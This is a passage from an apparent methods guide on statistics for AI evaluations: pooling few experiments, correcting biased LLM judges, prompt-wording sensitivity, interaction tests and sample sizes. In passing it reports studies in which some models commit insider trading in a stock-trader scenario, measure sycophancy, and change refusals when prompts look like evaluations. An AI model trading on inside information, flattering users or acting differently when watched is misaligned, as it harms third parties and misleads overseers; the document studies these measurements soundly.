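1. The mean of −23.3, −6.8 and −24.8 is −18.3 points.
2. The estimates differ from the mean by −5.0, +11.5 and −6.5, which gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{(25.0+132.3+42.3)/2} \approx 10.0$.
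3. The standard error of the mean is $10.0/\sqrt{3} \approx 5.8$.
4. With three estimates there are two degrees of freedom, so the multiplier for a 95% interval is 4.3 instead of the usual 1.96.
5. The interval is $-18.3 \pm 4.3 \times 5.8$, or about −43 to +6.5.

The interval includes zero mainly because of the multiplier. With a multiplier of 1.96, it would run from about −30 to −7. The larger multiplier is necessary because three results give a very imprecise estimate of how much the effect varies between experiments. If results are normally distributed, a sample standard deviation of 10 points from three estimates is compatible with a true standard deviation of about 5 to 63 points.

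For three estimates, the interval excludes zero only if their standard deviation is less than about 40% of their mean. Here it is 55%. A much more harmful result in one experiment can weaken the pooled evidence of harm by making the effects more variable. If the independent pool had shown a drop of 60 points instead of 24.8, the interval would have run from about −98 to +38.

Medical statisticians know this problem well. Bender (2025), in *Challenges and solution approaches for meta-analyses with very few studies*, describes three trials of sipuleucel-T, a treatment for prostate cancer. Each found significantly more fever among treated patients, but a standard pooled analysis using the *Hartung-Knapp method* gave a risk ratio of 2.88 with an interval from 0.70 to 11.92. This method resembles the calculation above but gives more weight to precise studies.

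### Four questions about an average

The pooled interval and the directional claim do not contradict each other, because they concern different things. Bender, Friede and colleagues (2018), in *Methods for evidence synthesis in the case of very few studies*, distinguish three models. A *common-effect model* assumes that every study has the same true effect. A *fixed-effects model* lets the effects differ but asks only about the average in the studies at hand. A *random-effects model* treats the studies as a sample from a larger set of possible studies:

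$$y_i = \mu + \delta_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \delta_i \sim N(0, \tau^2), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim N(0, v_i).$$

Here $y_i$ is the estimate from study $i$, $\mu$ is the average effect across all possible studies, $\delta_i$ is how far the true effect in study $i$ is from that average, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the study's chance error. More runs and tasks within a study reduce $v_i$, but estimating $\tau$ requires more studies.

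The next table shows these models applied to the planning experiments, with standard errors of about 3.8, 2.3 and 5.8 points. The last row gives a prediction interval, calculated as $\hat\mu \pm 4.3\sqrt{\hat\tau^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu)}$.

| Question | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| What is the effect, if it is the same everywhere? | −12.6 | −16.3 to −8.9 |
| What was the average effect in these three experiments? | −18.3 | −23.1 to −13.5 |
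| What is the average effect across all experiments like these? | −17.6 | −42.9 to +7.8 |
| What will the true effect be in the next such experiment? | −17.6 | −65 to +30 |

The first row is not credible. If the true effects were identical, estimates this far apart would occur only about one time in 10,000, and its interval contains none of the three estimates. That interval is also the narrowest in the table, which shows that pooling with the wrong model can make an estimate look more precise than it is.

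The second row is the closest to what Zhang and colleagues claimed. Its interval clearly excludes zero, and they could have reported it alongside their directional conclusion without assuming anything about other experiments. Bender and colleagues advise medical reviewers against this unweighted average because large studies usually provide better evidence than small ones. That objection matters less when the aim is only to summarise three experiments of broadly similar size.

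The last two rows concern experiments that nobody has run. Both rows also depend on the assumption that the three experiments are a random sample, which is doubtful because one team chose all three and used the same models and token limit in each.

### Whether a direction is enough

Bender and colleagues think that in some cases like this one, reviewers can state the direction of an effect without giving its size. This applies when a few high-quality studies all find significant effects in the same direction but the pooled interval is too wide to be useful.

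IQWiG, the German institute that assesses the benefits of new drugs, has made this a rule. According to Bender, a set of two or three studies is "clearly conclusive" if all are significant and point the same way. The planning experiments meet that condition and also fail the institute's test for a useful pooled estimate. According to an HTA ESIG (2025) presentation of the institute's methods, the pooled interval must lie within the range covered by the separate studies' intervals. The separate planning intervals run only from −37.2 to −2.8, and the pooled interval extends well beyond both ends.

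This rule counts significant results, which Cochrane forbids. But Cochrane mainly objects to treating non-significant studies as evidence of no effect, and all the studies here found significant results. The requirement for high-quality studies is harder to meet, because the screening of tasks may have biased the results.

The main argument against reporting only the direction is that it leaves out the size of the effect. A loss of 7 points might be acceptable if plans made the agent's work easier to supervise, but a loss of 25 probably would not be. *A Practical Guide to Evidence Synthesis* points out that declining to pool does not remove the differences between studies, and that summarizing them qualitatively can be more subjective than pooling. Cochrane similarly argues against using diversity among studies as a reason to count directions.

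IQWiG has itself moved towards pooling. Its *General Methods* (2025) made a Bayesian analysis the standard procedure when there are very few studies. Bender reports that, with three or four studies, the old approach left the extent of a drug's benefit unquantified in 23% of cases, compared with 6% under the new one. Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016) had found in *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity* that Bayesian intervals were a reasonable compromise between standard intervals, which were too narrow, and Hartung-Knapp intervals, which were too wide to be informative.

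The Bayesian method adds a prior for $\tau$, which measures how much effects vary between studies. With only three studies, the prior can determine the conclusion. Suppose an evaluator thinks smaller values of $\tau$ are more plausible and is 95% sure that it is below 20 points. The interval for the average planning effect is then about −32 to −4. If she raises that limit to 40 points, the interval is about −38 to +2, which includes zero. IQWiG bases its priors on its own meta-analyses from 2005 to 2021. Evaluators of AI agents have no obvious equivalent, so they would need to choose a prior before seeing the results and show how much the answer depends on it.

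### Explaining the different sizes

Finding out why the effects differ would be more useful. Zhang and colleagues later repeated the comparison on the same 40 tasks, with a planner that could only read files, and found an effect of −26.3 points (−33.3 to −19.6). The size of the effect was therefore fairly stable when the tasks stayed the same, so the −6.8 is more likely to be due to the tasks or the software than to chance.

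The effect of planning may depend on which tasks are used. In the main panel, planning lowered success by 33.3 points on tasks that direct execution had solved every time during screening, and by 15.2 points on tasks it had solved only once or twice. Zhang and colleagues present these subgroups as descriptive, but a difference in this direction is plausible because planning cannot lower success by much on tasks that direct execution rarely solves.

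Suppose planning made no difference on the 90 tasks that the screening removed, and that the subgroup averages apply to the remaining 70 candidates. The average effect over all 160 would then be

$$\frac{48 \times (-33.3) + 22 \times (-15.2) + 90 \times 0}{160} \approx -12.1.$$

This is about two thirds of the way from the main panel's result to the confirmation experiment's. Planning would have to raise success by more than 21 points on the removed tasks to bring the average to zero. The choice of tasks could therefore easily change the size of the effect but is less likely to reverse its direction.

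The direction of the effect reversed when Zhang and colleagues changed the workflow, letting the planner see the fault description and raising the limit to 24,000 tokens. Planning then increased success by 29.6 points (20.8 to 38.8). All three experiments in the directional claim had hidden the description and used the lower limit, so their agreement did not show that the direction could reverse under other settings.

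## When the grader or the prompt wording decides the direction

The three planning experiments agreed partly because they used the same settings. Most evaluations also use the same grader and prompt wording in every condition. If either favours one side of the comparison, all the results can point the same way even if there is no real effect, and pooling them will not remove the bias.

### A false difference from a validated judge

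*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) demonstrates the problem with 860 essays on four topics by US students learning English. Trained raters had already scored every essay, so the correct answer was known. The average rater scores for the four topics hardly differed, ranging from 3.06 to 3.15 on a five-point scale.

Arawjo then considered a hypothetical researcher who cannot afford human ratings for every essay. She averages the scores of six language models from six providers and checks this panel against human ratings of 30 randomly chosen essays per topic. Agreement is 0.66 on *Cohen's kappa*, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. By convention, 0.61 or higher counts as "substantial agreement", so she trusts the panel and tests for differences between topics.

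| Scores used | Test for any difference between the four topics |
|---|---|
| Judge panel, uncorrected | p = 0.0002 |
| Judge panel, corrected with 30 human ratings per topic | p = 0.31 |
| Human ratings of all 860 essays | p = 0.47 |

On average, the panel scored essays about being busy 0.15 points too high and essays about distance learning 0.06 points too low. The 0.21-point gap is more than twice the largest difference between topics in the human ratings.

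Kappa did not reveal this error because it mostly reflects how well a judge separates good essays from bad ones. A shift of 0.2 points barely affects that separation, but with about 200 essays per topic it is statistically significant. When Arawjo repeated the exercise with 300 different random samples of human ratings, the median kappa was 0.63. The uncorrected test does not use those ratings, so it gave the same false result every time. The corrected test found a difference in 5% of the samples, which is about the false positive rate expected at a threshold of 0.05.

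Higher agreement between a judge and people does not always reduce the risk of false positives. In Arawjo's simulations of rating scales, false positives were most common when kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that a judge with little random error agrees closely with people but also produces very precise averages, so even a small bias can look like a real difference. For pass-or-fail scores, higher agreement reduced the risk, but the false-positive rate could still be about 37% at a kappa of 0.81.

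A biased judge can also hide a real effect. In a second demonstration with synthetic data, a new prompt improved written feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but made it shorter, and the judge favoured long answers. The judge's scores showed a change of −0.08 points, with an interval from −1.15 to 0.98. After a correction based on 15 human-scored items per version, the estimate was +1.43, with an interval from 0.53 to 2.32. If the judge had favoured length somewhat more strongly, it would have scored the better version lower than the original.

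### How a few human labels remove the bias

The correction is called *prediction-powered inference*. It assumes that the judge may be biased and uses a small set of human scores to measure the bias. For an average score, it works as follows:

1. The judge scores all $N$ answers from one version of the model. Call its score for answer $i$ $f_i$.
2. People score $n$ of those answers, chosen at random. Call the human score $y_i$.
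3. On these $n$ answers, the average of $y_i - f_i$ estimates how far the judge's scores are from human scores.
4. Adding this average to the judge's overall average gives the corrected estimate:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{labelled}} (y_i - f_i).$$

5. The confidence interval accounts for the chance error in both terms.

The researcher does this separately for each version and compares the corrected averages. The next table shows a fictional example in which a judge scores 400 answers per version from 1 to 10 and people score 40 of them. It assumes a standard deviation of 2 for the scores and 1.5 for the gap between human and judge scores.

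| | Old version | New version | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average | 6.0 | 6.6 | +0.6 (0.3 to 0.9) |
| Human minus judge | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Corrected average | 5.9 | 6.0 | +0.1 (−0.6 to +0.8) |

The judge's bias affects the comparison only if it differs between the two versions. If the judge had overrated both equally, the original comparison would have been correct.

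The corrected interval is wide because the bias estimate comes from 40 answers per version. If the researcher subtracted 0.5 from the judge's result and kept the original margin of error, she would report an interval from about −0.2 to +0.4. That interval would be much too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the bias estimate.

When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the standard error of each corrected average is roughly the standard deviation of $y_i - f_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. A judge that overrates every answer by exactly two points would therefore be as useful as a perfect one, while a judge whose errors vary unpredictably adds much less. A refinement of the method gives the judge's scores a weight between 0 and 1, so a poor judge has little influence.

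Arawjo expresses the benefit as the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1-\rho^2(1-n/N)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. For the essays, $\rho^2$ was 0.42, so 30 labels per topic were worth about 47. The judge's 860 scores therefore contributed much less information than their number suggests.

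The method requires people to label a random sample of answers. If they label only the answers they find interesting, the judge's bias on those answers may differ from its bias on the rest. The researcher must also not use the same labels to improve the judge's instructions, because the judge would then look more accurate on those answers than it is on others.

Prediction-powered inference also treats human scores as the truth. In OpenAI's biology study, for instance, the human graders may themselves have favoured more detailed answers, and the correction would have reproduced that preference.

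### Why more conditions make the false result more convincing

Suppose a developer compares two versions of a model on several prompts, with one judge throughout. The estimated difference on prompt $k$ is

$$D_k = \delta_k + b + \varepsilon_k,$$

where $\delta_k$ is the true difference, $b$ is the judge's bias towards the new version and $\varepsilon_k$ is chance error. If the versions are equally good, every $\delta_k$ is zero and the sign of $D_k$ depends only on the bias and chance. With a standard error of $s$, the new version leads on a given prompt with probability $\Phi(b/s)$, where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function.

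The table assumes that both versions truly pass about half the time and that the judge adds ten percentage points to the new version's pass rate. It leaves out ties. The last column gives the chance that the new version leads on at least 15 of 20 prompts, enough for a significant result in a two-sided sign test.

| Samples per version on each prompt | New version leads on one prompt | Leads on all of six | Sign test favours it with 20 prompts |
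|---|---|---|---|
| Any number, unbiased judge | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| 10, biased judge | 67% | 9% | 32% |
| 50, biased judge | 84% | 35% | 92% |
| 200, biased judge | 98% | 87% | Nearly 100% |

Taking more samples per prompt makes the false pattern more uniform, because chance error is less likely to flip a sign. Adding prompts makes the count more persuasive, even though the model hasn't changed. At 50 samples per version, going from six prompts to 20 raises the chance of a significant sign test from 35% to 92%.

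Pooling has the same weakness. With six prompts and 50 samples per version on each prompt, the average difference would be about 10 points, with an interval from 2 to 18. With 20 prompts and 200 samples, the interval would run from about 8 to 12. The true difference is zero, so the extra data only narrow the interval around the wrong value. A hierarchical model would not help, because its estimate of the average effect would include the bias.

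### Rewording that moves scores in both directions

Prompt wording is another shared choice. In a five-day project in 2026, a small team tested how much wording affects evaluations of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. They reworded the prompts of MASK, which tests honesty; APE, which tests whether a model tries to persuade people; and their own test of *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

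The team used GPT-4o-mini to write 26 variations, including typos, formatting changes and shifts in tone or framing, and ran them on 14 models from Llama 3.1 8B to Opus 4.8. They expected deeper changes to have larger effects and more capable models to be less sensitive, but found neither trend. In their main figure, the average change in misalignment score for each kind of rewording had no consistent direction across models or evaluations, apart from a few exceptions.

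A researcher who tried only one rewording on one model could have concluded that it made the model more misaligned or less, depending on which rewording and model she picked. If she had used only the original wording, she could not have noticed that the wording affected the result.

Some of the disagreement was probably chance. The team had only two or three base prompts per evaluation, and ran each variation four times and each original 20 times. For a pass-or-fail score near 50% with two base prompts, the standard error of a change would be about 19 percentage points. The team therefore compared the size of the changes, ignoring direction, with the size of those from repeating the original prompt. In the sycophancy test, rewording produced larger changes in almost every model. The evidence was weaker in the other two tests. This comparison is fair only if both kinds of change come from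 equal numbers of runs, because smaller samples produce larger changes by chance.

*Minor wording changes produce major shifts in AI behavior*, from Aithos, used far larger samples. The researchers wrote 36 versions of a published scenario in which a model acts as a stock trader and can use inside information to save its company. They kept the dilemma the same and ran each version 300 times on seven models. The GPT and Claude models never broke the law. The other four did, and for three of them the rate of lawbreaking ranged from 0% to a high of between 70% and 88%, depending on superficial details.

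In all four models, the published wording produced a higher rate of insider trading than the average across versions of the prompt. A researcher who used only that wording would have overestimated the rate in all of them, and the agreement between models would have made the overestimate look reliable. Aithos suggests that the published wording may contain subtle cues that the rewordings removed, or that the models had learned from the published paper during training. Either cause could affect several models at once.

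A consistent association can also leave its cause unclear. *Eval related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts across 32k* reports on 32,000 runs with six models. Whether a prompt looked like an evaluation or like real use predicted changes in refusals across models. In a later version of the experiment, the author added single clauses to prompts, and none had a reliable effect.

### Which errors shrink with more data

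Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, separates the errors that more test items can reduce from those that depend on how the researcher set up the evaluation. A simplified version of his formula for the variance of an average score is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}}}{V} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}\times\text{judge}}}{NM} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{prompt}\times\text{judge}}}{VM} + \dots$$

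for $N$ items, $V$ prompt wordings and $M$ judges. A term shrinks with more items only if $N$ is in its denominator. With one judge and one wording, the second, third and fifth terms stay the same size however many items the researcher adds.

Messing estimated these terms for AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using 141 responses from four models and three language models as judges.

| Source of variation | Share of the variance | Shrinks with more responses |
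|---|---|---|
| Which judges the researcher uses | 43.8% | No |
| Differences between responses within a hazard category | 20.8% | Yes |
| Judges' disagreements about particular responses | 16.7% | Yes |
| Judges' different reactions to the wording of their instructions | 12.4% | No |
| Wording of the instructions alone | Under 0.5% | No |

With these shares, quadrupling the number of responses would reduce the standard error by only about 15 to 18%. The usual formula, which treats responses as the only source of error, predicts a reduction of 50%. Messing projects that going from one judge and one wording to three of each would reduce the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost.

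The small share of variance due to wording is compatible with the insider-trading results. Messing varied the judges' instructions and kept the models' responses fixed, whereas Aithos varied the task itself, which changed what the models did. The share also depends on which wordings a researcher includes. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, four wordings accounted for 2.7% of the variance. Including a fifth, which omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, would have raised that to 70%, but Messing excluded it because many of the responses were cut off before the model gave an answer.

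Intervals that ignore errors from the choice of judge and prompt wording become less reliable as the sample grows. Messing tested intervals based on one judge and one wording on 4,676 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. The target was the average over three judges and five wordings. The 95% intervals contained the target reasonably often with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

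The decomposition measures how much judges disagree, not whether they are right. If all three judges favour long answers equally, the judge terms will be small, but the average will still be wrong. Messing leaves correctness to be checked against known answers or human labels, so his method complements prediction-powered inference but cannot replace it.

### A test for effects of opposite sign

When an effect is positive in some conditions and negative in others, the researcher needs to know whether the true effects differ in direction or chance flipped some of the signs. Medical statisticians call a true difference in direction a *qualitative interaction*, as when a drug helps men and harms women. If the drug helps both but by different amounts, they call it a *quantitative interaction*. Gail and Simon published the standard test for a qualitative interaction in 1985. Its null hypothesis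 is that no two conditions have true effects of opposite sign.

1. Divide each estimated effect by its standard error to get $z_i$.
2. Add up $z_i^2$ over the conditions with positive estimates to get $Q^+$, and over those with negative estimates to get $Q^-$.
3. Take the smaller sum, $Q = \min(Q^+, Q^-)$. It is large only if the evidence is strong in both directions.
4. For $K$ independent conditions, calculate

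$$p = \sum_{h=1}^{K-1} \binom{K-1}{h}\frac{1}{2^{K-1}}\,P(\chi^2_h > Q),$$

where $\chi^2_h$ is a chi-squared variable with $h$ degrees of freedom.

The formula covers the worst case under the null hypothesis, in which one effect is enormous and the others are zero. The estimate of each of the $K-1$ zero effects is then equally likely to be positive or negative, which explains the coin-flip weights. *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (Hudson and Shojaie, 2020) points out that with two conditions, the p-value reduces to half the tail probability of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, which is the one-sided p-value of the weaker result. SAS's *The FREQ Procedure* covers the general case for differences in rates, and Held's *gailSimon* provides an R function that takes only the estimates and standard errors.

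The insider-trading scenario is a real example. Aithos changed only the name of the trading company, and the table shows how often Llama-3.3-70B broke the law under each name.

| Company name | Rate of insider trading | Change from original name (standard error) | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhiteStone Inc (original) | 77.3% | | |
| Phoenix Asset Management | 88.3% | +11.0 (3.0) | +3.6 |
| Granite Capital | 53.0% | −24.3 (3.8) | −6.5 |
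| Meridian Partners | 43.0% | −34.3 (3.7) | −9.2 |

Here $Q^+$ is about 13 and $Q^-$ is about 126, so $Q$ is 13 and p is about 0.0005. This p-value is approximate because the three changes share a baseline, but it would be below 0.01 even if their errors were perfectly correlated. Changing the company name can therefore raise or lower the rate, and a researcher who tried only one alternative name would learn little about the others.

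The test often misses real reversals. *Subgroup analyses in confirmatory clinical trials* describes it as biased and not very powerful. If two conditions have opposite true effects, each two standard errors from zero, the test detects the reversal only about 41% of the time at the 0.05 level. With six conditions, a single negative estimate must be at least 2.7 standard errors below zero for the test to reject. If all six estimates are positive, $Q$ is zero and the test cannot reject, but some of the true effects could still be negative.

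The weaker claim that an effect is present in one condition and absent in another is even harder to establish. An evaluator might report that a prompt affects model A but not model B because the difference is significant only in A. Hudson and Shojaie explain that this is unreliable because a real effect in B could easily be too small for the study to detect. No amount of data can show that an effect is exactly zero. They propose testing instead whether one effect is at least some chosen number of times as large as the other.

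### Conditions chosen after the results

These tests assume that the researcher defined the conditions before seeing the results. Suppose a change has no effect on any of 20 prompts, and chance makes ten results positive and ten negative. The researcher notices that the positive ones mostly involve short questions and reports that the change helps with short questions and harms long ones. Grouping the results by sign puts each group's average about 2.5 standard errors from zero. Gail and Simon's test on the two groups then gives p of about 0.006, even though the groups differ only by chance.

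The prompt-variation project faced a milder version of this problem. Its clearest result was that hypothetical framing consistently increased sycophancy scores. But the team had 26 variations and three evaluations, or 78 combinations. If rewording had no effect and there were no ties, at least 12 of the 14 models would agree in direction by chance in about 1.3% of combinations, or about one of the 78. The team acknowledged that they might be cherry-picking, but noted that an earlier study had found hypothetical framing could bypass models' safeguards. That finding makes this result more plausible than an equally consistent one without earlier evidence.

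Selection can also happen before anyone else sees the data. If a developer tests $K$ equally good variants and publishes the best score, the expected inflation is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)] \times \sigma,$$

where the $Z_i$ are independent standard normal variables and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measurement error. Messing cites a report that one developer privately tested 27 Llama 4 variants on Chatbot Arena before launch. For 27 variants, the expected maximum is about two, so the best score would exceed the true one by about two standard deviations. Messing also cites Baumann and colleagues, who found that someone free to choose the model and prompt used to label texts could reverse the direction of 68% of statistically significant effects.

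A researcher can prevent most of this by deciding on the judge, the wordings and the list of conditions before running the evaluation. *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* similarly gives more weight to a significant difference between subgroups if it comes from a small number of comparisons defined in advance.

### Designs that can expose a shared error

Adding a second judge helps most when it is a different kind of grader. The essay panel already contained models from six providers, and their average was still biased. Automatic tests can check the judge on code, and a fixed answer key can check it on factual questions. If the new version wins under both graders, the judge's preference for a style is a less likely explanation, although the tests or the answer key may also have faults.

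Where no such check exists, human labels are the best option. Arawjo recommends at least 30 per condition, so a developer who wants to correct the scores of two versions separately on each of six prompts would need 360 labels. If she only needs the average effect, she would need 60, for 30 answers drawn at random from all of each version's answers. The extra labeling needed to correct each direction separately is another reason to estimate an average instead of counting directions.

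Testing several wordings of each task shows whether the direction of the effect depends on the phrasing. The developer should run both versions on every wording and report the result for each wording as well as the average. If one model writes all the rewordings, they may reflect its usual phrasing, so including some written by people would help.

She can also run a comparison where no effect should appear. The simplest is to compare two batches of answers from the old version, which checks whether her analysis finds differences too often. This cannot reveal a preference for length, since both batches have answers of similar length. To test for that, she could have another model lengthen the old answers without adding content, confirm by hand that it did so, and score both sets with the judge. Any systematic gain for the longer answers shows how much length alone raises the judge's scores.

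A bias can be real even if the control shows no significant sign of it. Suppose the new version scores 10 points higher than the old one, and the padded answers score 2 points higher than the originals, each with a standard error of 3. If padding reproduces the new version's extra length, subtracting the control leaves a difference of 8 points. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is $\sqrt{3^2+3^2} \approx 4.2$, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.3 to +16.3. The control needs about as many samples as the main comparison, or it will be too imprecise to rule out the bias.

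## How many samples are enough, and what the software does

Collecting more samples reduces chance error but cannot remove bias. A developer can calculate in advance how many samples she needs, and the number depends heavily on how she analyzes the data. With realistic sample sizes, a real effect often does not appear in the same direction in every condition, even though a simple average of the same data would detect it.

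### Eight conditions and a ten-point effect

Suppose a new version of a model raises the success rate from 30% to 40% on each of eight tasks. The developer draws $n$ separate samples from each version on each task, so the eight comparisons are independent, and her grader is unbiased. The estimated difference on one task has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.4 \times 0.6}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.45}{n}},$$

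which is 15 points with 20 samples per version. By the normal approximation, the chance that the difference is positive is $\Phi(0.1/\sqrt{0.45/n})$, and the chance that all eight are positive is the eighth power of that.

The table compares three ways of testing for the effect. A two-sided sign test on eight conditions is significant only if all eight agree, so its power is almost equal to the chance that all eight differences are in the true direction. The pooled test divides the average of the eight differences by its standard error. The t-test also uses the average, but it treats each task as one observation and estimates the standard error from how much the eight differences vary.

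| Samples per version on each task | Right direction on one task | Right direction on all eight (sign test) | Pooled test | t-test on eight differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 75% | 10% | 47% | 37% |
| 50 | 85% | 28% | 85% | 72% |
| 100 | 93% | 57% | 99% | 95% |
| 200 | 98% | 87% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

To detect this effect 80% of the time, the pooled test needs about 45 samples per version on each task and the sign test about 166. The sign test needs more because it gives a gain of 1 point the same weight as a gain of 30. If the developer committed to the direction in advance, gains on seven out of eight tasks would be enough, and the sign test's power would rise to 36% with 20 samples and 67% with 50. A one-sided pooled test would still have more power, at 60% and 91%.

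She could also spread the same number of samples over more tasks. If she used 16 tasks with 25 samples each, instead of eight with 50, a two-sided sign test would need 13 plus signs to reach significance and would have about 49% power instead of 28%. The pooled test would have 85% power either way.

Ties change these figures slightly. With 20 samples, the two versions get the same score on about 11% of tasks. The normal approximation splits those ties evenly between wins and losses, so the chance of eight strict improvements is closer to 5%. A sign test that drops ties can reach significance with six wins and no losses, which brings its power to about 15%.

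### What a mixed result means, and what a clean sweep means

With 20 samples per version, the most likely result is six plus signs out of eight. A developer who saw six might conclude that the effect was inconsistent or absent (the sign test gives p = 0.29), even though the true gain is identical on every task. But six out of eight is nearly three times as likely with this effect as with none. Five out of eight is about equally likely with the effect (21%) and without it (22%), so even that result is not evidence against the effect.

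Counting significant results, the method Cochrane rejects, would also mislead her, because with 50 samples per version she should expect only one or two of the eight tasks to show a significant result.

If all eight differences are positive even though the samples are small, the effect may be larger than the developer expected. If the new version raised the success rate by 40 points, from 30% to 70%, all eight differences would be positive about 98% of the time with 20 samples per version, compared with 10% for a ten-point effect. A developer who had thought the ten-point effect four times as likely as the 40-point one should, after seeing eight positive differences, think the 40-point effect two and a half times as likely as the ten-point one.

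The average difference would tell her more about the size of the effect than the signs do. If the average is near 40 points, she should expect eight plus signs, but a grader that favours the new version strongly enough would produce the same numbers. If the average is about 10 points, eight plus signs are surprising, because independent differences with a standard error of 15 points should vary enough for some to be negative. In that case, she should check whether the conditions share a baseline, which would make the differences more alike.

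### Planning the number of samples

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out what became a common reference for this kind of calculation. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. To detect a true difference of $\delta$ between versions A and B, an evaluation needs

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

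questions. Here $\omega^2$ is the variance of the true difference from question to question, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of each version's answers to a given question, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per question. For a two-sided 0.05 threshold and 80% power, the first factor is $(1.96+0.84)^2$, or about 7.85.

In the eight-task example, the bracket is 0.45 and $\delta$ is 0.1, so $n$ is about 353. The developer needs about 353 samples per version on a single task to detect the effect on that task. To detect the average effect across all eight tasks, the developer needs about 353 samples per version in total, or about 45 per task. Detecting an effect half as large would take about four times as many samples.

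Under the assumptions Miller considers reasonable, detecting a difference of three points takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. In another of his examples, sampling two answers per question instead of one reduces the variance of a score by a third, and sampling four reduces it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, is not a good substitute for averaging several answers per question. Miller shows that it can turn noise that averaging would remove into variation between questions, which averaging cannot remove. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found about the same total noise at temperatures of 0.8 and 0.2, but most of it came from the models' answers at 0.8 and from the questions at 0.2.

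### Pairing the questions

The developer can get much more from the same number of samples by giving both versions the same questions and analysing the difference on each question. Some questions are hard for both versions, and that shared difficulty cancels out. If the two versions' scores have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the difference on one question is

$$p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B) - 2\rho\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}.$$

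At success rates of 30% and 40%, a correlation of 0.5 between paired results reduces the variance of the difference on each question from 0.45 to about 0.23. One paired question then gives about as much information as two unpaired ones. With 20 questions on each of eight tasks, the pooled test's power rises from 47% to 76%, and the chance that all eight tasks show a positive difference rises from 10% to 22%.

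A correlation of 0.5 is a reasonable planning assumption. Wang compared many pairs of models on many evaluations and found that the standard error of a paired difference is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. A correlation of 0.5 implies this when the two models have similar accuracy. However, the rule comes entirely from tests with right or wrong answers, and it fits less well when models are close to guessing.

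Pairing and drawing several answers per question work better together than either does alone. On HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, Wang calculates that two models must differ by about 12 points for an unpaired comparison to be significant. Either pairing or averaging over answers reduces this to about 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. In one comparison of two training runs on SWE-bench Verified, the paired difference had a z-score of 1.7 with one answer per question. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5.

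Pairing also lets the developer apply the sign test to individual questions instead of whole tasks. When each version gives one right-or-wrong answer to a question, every question is a win, a loss or a tie, and all wins are the same size. A sign test over questions therefore discards almost no information, and Wang shows that with many questions it agrees with the usual standard error. The test wastes information only when the developer first reduces each task's 20 questions to a single sign. In the paired version of the example, she would expect about 27 wins and 11 losses among the 160 questions, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.01.

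### When samples come in groups

All of these calculations assume that the questions are independent. Many evaluations ask several questions about one passage of text, or translate one question into several languages, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which first add up how far the scores in each group lie from the average:

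$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c T_c^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, and $T_c$ is the sum of each score in group $c$ minus the overall average. If the scores within a group are unrelated, these differences partly cancel, and the formula gives a value close to the usual standard error. If the scores within each group are identical, each group counts as one observation. Accounting for groups raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which asks 250 mathematics questions in ten languages.

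The *design effect* gives a quick estimate of the same loss. For groups of average size $m$ and a correlation of $r$ between results in the same group, it multiplies the number of samples needed by $1+(m-1)r$. Suppose the developer reaches 50 samples per task by asking ten questions five times each. If the differences between versions on the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 2.2, and her 50 samples give about as much information as 23 independent ones.

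Large groups of related questions can raise the number of questions needed even when the correlation within groups is tiny. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the ten best models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. The models ranked fourth and fifth differed by 6.6 points, and detecting that gap would take 432 questions if the questions were independent. But the gap came mainly from a few subjects, and the correlation within subjects was 0.036. Allowing for that correlation raised the requirement to 13,621 questions, more than the test contains.

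### How often leaderboards fall short

Kotawala proposes that leaderboards publish a *resolution ratio*, the number of questions in the benchmark divided by the number needed to detect the displayed gap with 80% power. A ratio below 1 means the benchmark has too few questions to detect a gap of that size with that power. Of 40 comparisons between five small open-weight models, 11 had ratios below 1, including all those with gaps of 2 points or less and none with gaps above 5 points. Among the nine comparisons between neighbouring models in the MMLU-Pro top ten, four had ratios below 1, or six after the adjustment for subjects.

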